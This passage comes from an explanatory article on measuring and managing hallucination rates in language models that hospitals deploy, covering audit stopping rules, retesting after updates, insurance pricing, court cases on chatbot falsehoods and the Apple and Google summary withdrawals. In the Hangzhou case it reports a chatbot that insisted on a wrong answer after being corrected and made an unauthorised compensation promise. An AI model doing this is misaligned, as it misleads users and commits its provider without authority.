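The purchasing rules come from an executive order of July 2025 and a memo that the Office of Management and Budget issued that December. Under a principle called "truth-seeking", agencies should buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. At a minimum, vendors must supply documents such as a model card and a usage policy, and give users a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluation results. A vendor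 that loses a contract for noncompliance may have to pay for the model's removal. This gives vendors a financial reason to care about truthfulness, but without an agreed error rate, agencies will often find it hard to show that a vendor has failed to comply.

The buyer therefore still has to set a tolerance under all three sets of rules, though the rules may help a hospital get the evidence to compare with that tolerance.

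### Sampled audits and stopping rules

An error rate measured before release can go out of date, so a hospital needs to keep measuring it. A random sample is preferable to relying on complaints, which leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

Suppose the hospital with 10,000 summaries a month has physicians check 100 of them every week against the patients' records. This takes about 17 hours a week, at 30 claims per summary and 20 seconds per claim. Before launch, the hospital decides to pause the system whenever two or more of the 100 contain an invented detail. The table shows how that rule would perform.

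| True share of summaries with an invented detail | Chance of a pause in any one week | Average wait for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.7% | 58 weeks |
| 0.5% | 9% | 11 weeks |
| 1% | 26% | 4 weeks |
| 2% | 60% | Under 2 weeks |
| 5% | 96% | About a week |

A good system, with an error rate of 0.2%, would cause a false alarm about once every 13 months, which most hospitals could tolerate. If an update raised the rate to 2%, an average of nearly 80 summaries with an invented detail would still go out before the system was paused. Checking 200 summaries a week would shorten the wait but double the checking work.

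Serious errors need a stricter rule. In an earlier example, an update made a system drop the word "not" from allergy records and put 98 patients at risk in one month. If those errors were spread evenly, the first week's audit would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A rule requiring two errors would often let the system run for another week, so one confirmed error in the most serious grades should be enough to stop it the same day.

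The hospital should write these rules down before launch for the same reason that it sets its tolerance before testing. Once staff depend on a tool and a manager has told the board how much time it saves, somebody will argue that two errors in 100 could be bad luck. That is possible, and the rule already allows for it. Without a rule, the hospital would have to decide the question again every week, usually with the people who chose the tool present.

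A stopping rule should also name the person who can switch the system off, describe what staff will do instead, and state the conditions for bringing the system back. The obvious requirement is that it pass the original test again, for example by making at most four errors in 1,000 summaries. Otherwise the system may return unfixed after a week without problems.

### Retesting when the model changes

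Laboratories also retest their models, but for different reasons. OpenAI applies its framework to an update that could plausibly reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. It says that models it has distilled (trained to imitate a larger model), fine-tuned or quantized from one below the "High" level will not ordinarily need additional safety measures. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version only when meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Neither policy would require retesting a version because it had become worse at reporting drug doses.

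A hospital should therefore set its own triggers for retesting, and these should cover more than a new model name. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to software developers as "chat-latest", a name that refers to whatever model is current. Software that used this name would have begun sending questions to a different model without anyone at the hospital changing the code. In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without changing its name. Changes to instructions, settings, search software or the format of patients' records should also trigger at least a short retest.

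If a vendor offers a fixed version, the contract should specify it, but that version will be available only for a limited time. OpenAI kept GPT-5.3 Instant available to paying ChatGPT users for three months after its successor arrived, then planned to retire it. A hospital that needs four months to approve a new version would lose the old version before it had approved the new one, and could not simply go back if the new one failed its test.

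The most efficient retest runs both versions on the same saved cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, only the new version is wrong on 12 and only the old version is wrong on three. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation uses only those 15 cases, but the hospital has to do more work to find them. With the Epic summarising tool, most regenerated summaries differed in meaning even without an update, so physicians would have to read many pairs.

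The FDA has a formal version of this arrangement. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hospital could ask vendors of unregulated tools for the same kind of plan.

### Insurance

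Insurers lose money when they underestimate an error rate, so their prices provide a useful second opinion on it. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform badly. According to the *Financial Times*, a single mistake would not trigger a payment, but the policy might pay if the share of correct information a chatbot gave fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy requires measuring performance with the same method before the cover starts and after the loss.

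The insurer can set its price using the formula for serious errors. At the hospital with 10,000 summaries a month, 5% of invented details are serious and reviewers miss 40% of those. If 1% of summaries contain an invented detail, 24 serious errors a year get through. If one in 100 of these leads to a claim for $200,000, the expected cost is $48,000 a year, to which the insurer adds its expenses and profit.

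A cautious insurer would use the upper bound of the error rate. If a hospital had found no errors in 100 summaries, it could show only that its rate was probably below 3%, and the insurer would put the expected cost at $144,000 a year. Checking 200 more would take physicians about 33 hours. If they found no errors, the upper bound would fall to 1% and the expected cost would fall by $96,000 a year.

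Insurance works less well when many customers use the same model, because one faulty update could cause errors in hundreds of hospitals at once. A car insurer, by contrast, can count on most of its drivers not crashing on the same day. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several US insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A hospital should therefore check whether its existing policy still covers an error that began with a model.

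### Who is responsible for a false statement

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai compares recent cases from China, the United States and Germany. Cai, who manages AI governance at the drug company Novartis, identifies several recurring questions. Can a provider avoid responsibility by blaming the AI or calling itself a neutral platform? Must it eliminate hallucinations or only take reasonable steps against them? Did the false statement cause a harm the law recognises?

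In the Chinese case, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation based on that promise, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Cai reports that the court found an AI is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the provider. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if at fault, and found no fault because the provider had given warnings and built in safeguards against hallucination. The student had also shown no actual harm.

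In a similar American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary included a false claim that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and had soon established that the statement was false, so the judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. She also found no evidence of negligence, and Walters had suffered no damage, since Riehl never published the claim.

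A German court was stricter with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a campaigning organisation. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. German law allows a court to prohibit a false statement of fact without finding that anyone was careless, so good safeguards were no defence. Much of the contrast with the other two cases is probably explained by the remedy, since Campact wanted the statement to stop, while Walters and the student wanted money. Grok's statement was also visible to anyone on X, whereas ChatGPT's went to one journalist, who knew it was false.

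The providers' two victories should give a hospital little comfort, because in both cases the user spotted the error and nobody suffered a loss. A patient who had received the wrong drug would have no trouble showing harm, and a warning the patient never saw would be a poor defence. The main issue would then be fault. A provider would have good evidence of care if it had tested its system, met a sensible limit and audited the system afterwards, but if it had measured a high rate of wrong doses and released the system anyway, that measurement would be strong evidence against it. Not measuring is hardly safer, since failing to test a product for an obvious danger can itself be careless.

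The organisation that uses the model may also have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement discounts. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The award was only about C$800, but the reasoning would apply to a clinic whose chatbot gives a patient the wrong instructions before surgery.

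Europe is also moving away from the fault-based approach that the Hangzhou court took. Under a revised EU directive, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if the maker was not careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Pure information is still not a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a false sentence from a model is a defect in the software or just bad information.

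### Two withdrawals

Apple's iPhones used a model to condense several notifications into one line. In December 2024 the BBC complained that iPhones had displayed, under its name, a false summary that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, whom US prosecutors had charged with murdering an insurance executive, was alive and in custody. In January 2025 another summary described Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps on 16 January.

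As far as the public record shows, that decision rested on a handful of examples and the publishers' anger. Nobody outside Apple knew what share of news summaries was false. Apple had run its own tests, and in June 2024 it described how people had rated 750 summaries for each kind of use. If one news summary in 1,000 was badly wrong, a sample of 750 would have a 47% chance of containing none of them. At the same rate, a million phones each showing ten news summaries a day would show 10,000 badly wrong ones daily.

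A larger test on news alerts could well have caught the problem. Finding no serious error in 3,000 summaries would have supported a serious error rate below one in 1,000. Comparing a one-line summary with a few headlines takes perhaps ten seconds, so the check would have taken about eight hours. Apple would still have had to decide what rate was acceptable. The BBC, whose name appeared above the false sentences, would surely have chosen a lower rate than Apple.

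On 2 January 2026 *The Guardian* published an investigation into AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that these patients need the opposite, because many struggle to keep up their weight and may become too weak for treatment. Another overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests with little context and without accounting for a patient's age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease might wrongly think their results were fine. By 11 January Google had removed the overviews for two questions about liver tests. It said its clinicians had reviewed the newspaper's examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and came from good websites.

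Google may have been right about that and still right to remove the overviews. A test that checked only the overviews' claims, however many cases it included, would probably have passed the liver overview, because the danger lay in what it left out. Physicians with a list of what an answer about liver tests must contain would have had a good chance of noticing the omission. But comparing the pancreatic cancer advice with clinical guidelines should have exposed the problem, if the test had included that question.

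The removal was also narrow, as *The Guardian* found that slightly different wordings of the liver question still produced an overview. Blocking a question stops one known error, but the same fault can reappear when someone words the question differently. A hospital that finds one such fault should pause the whole category of answers, write fifty variants of the question and see how many fail.
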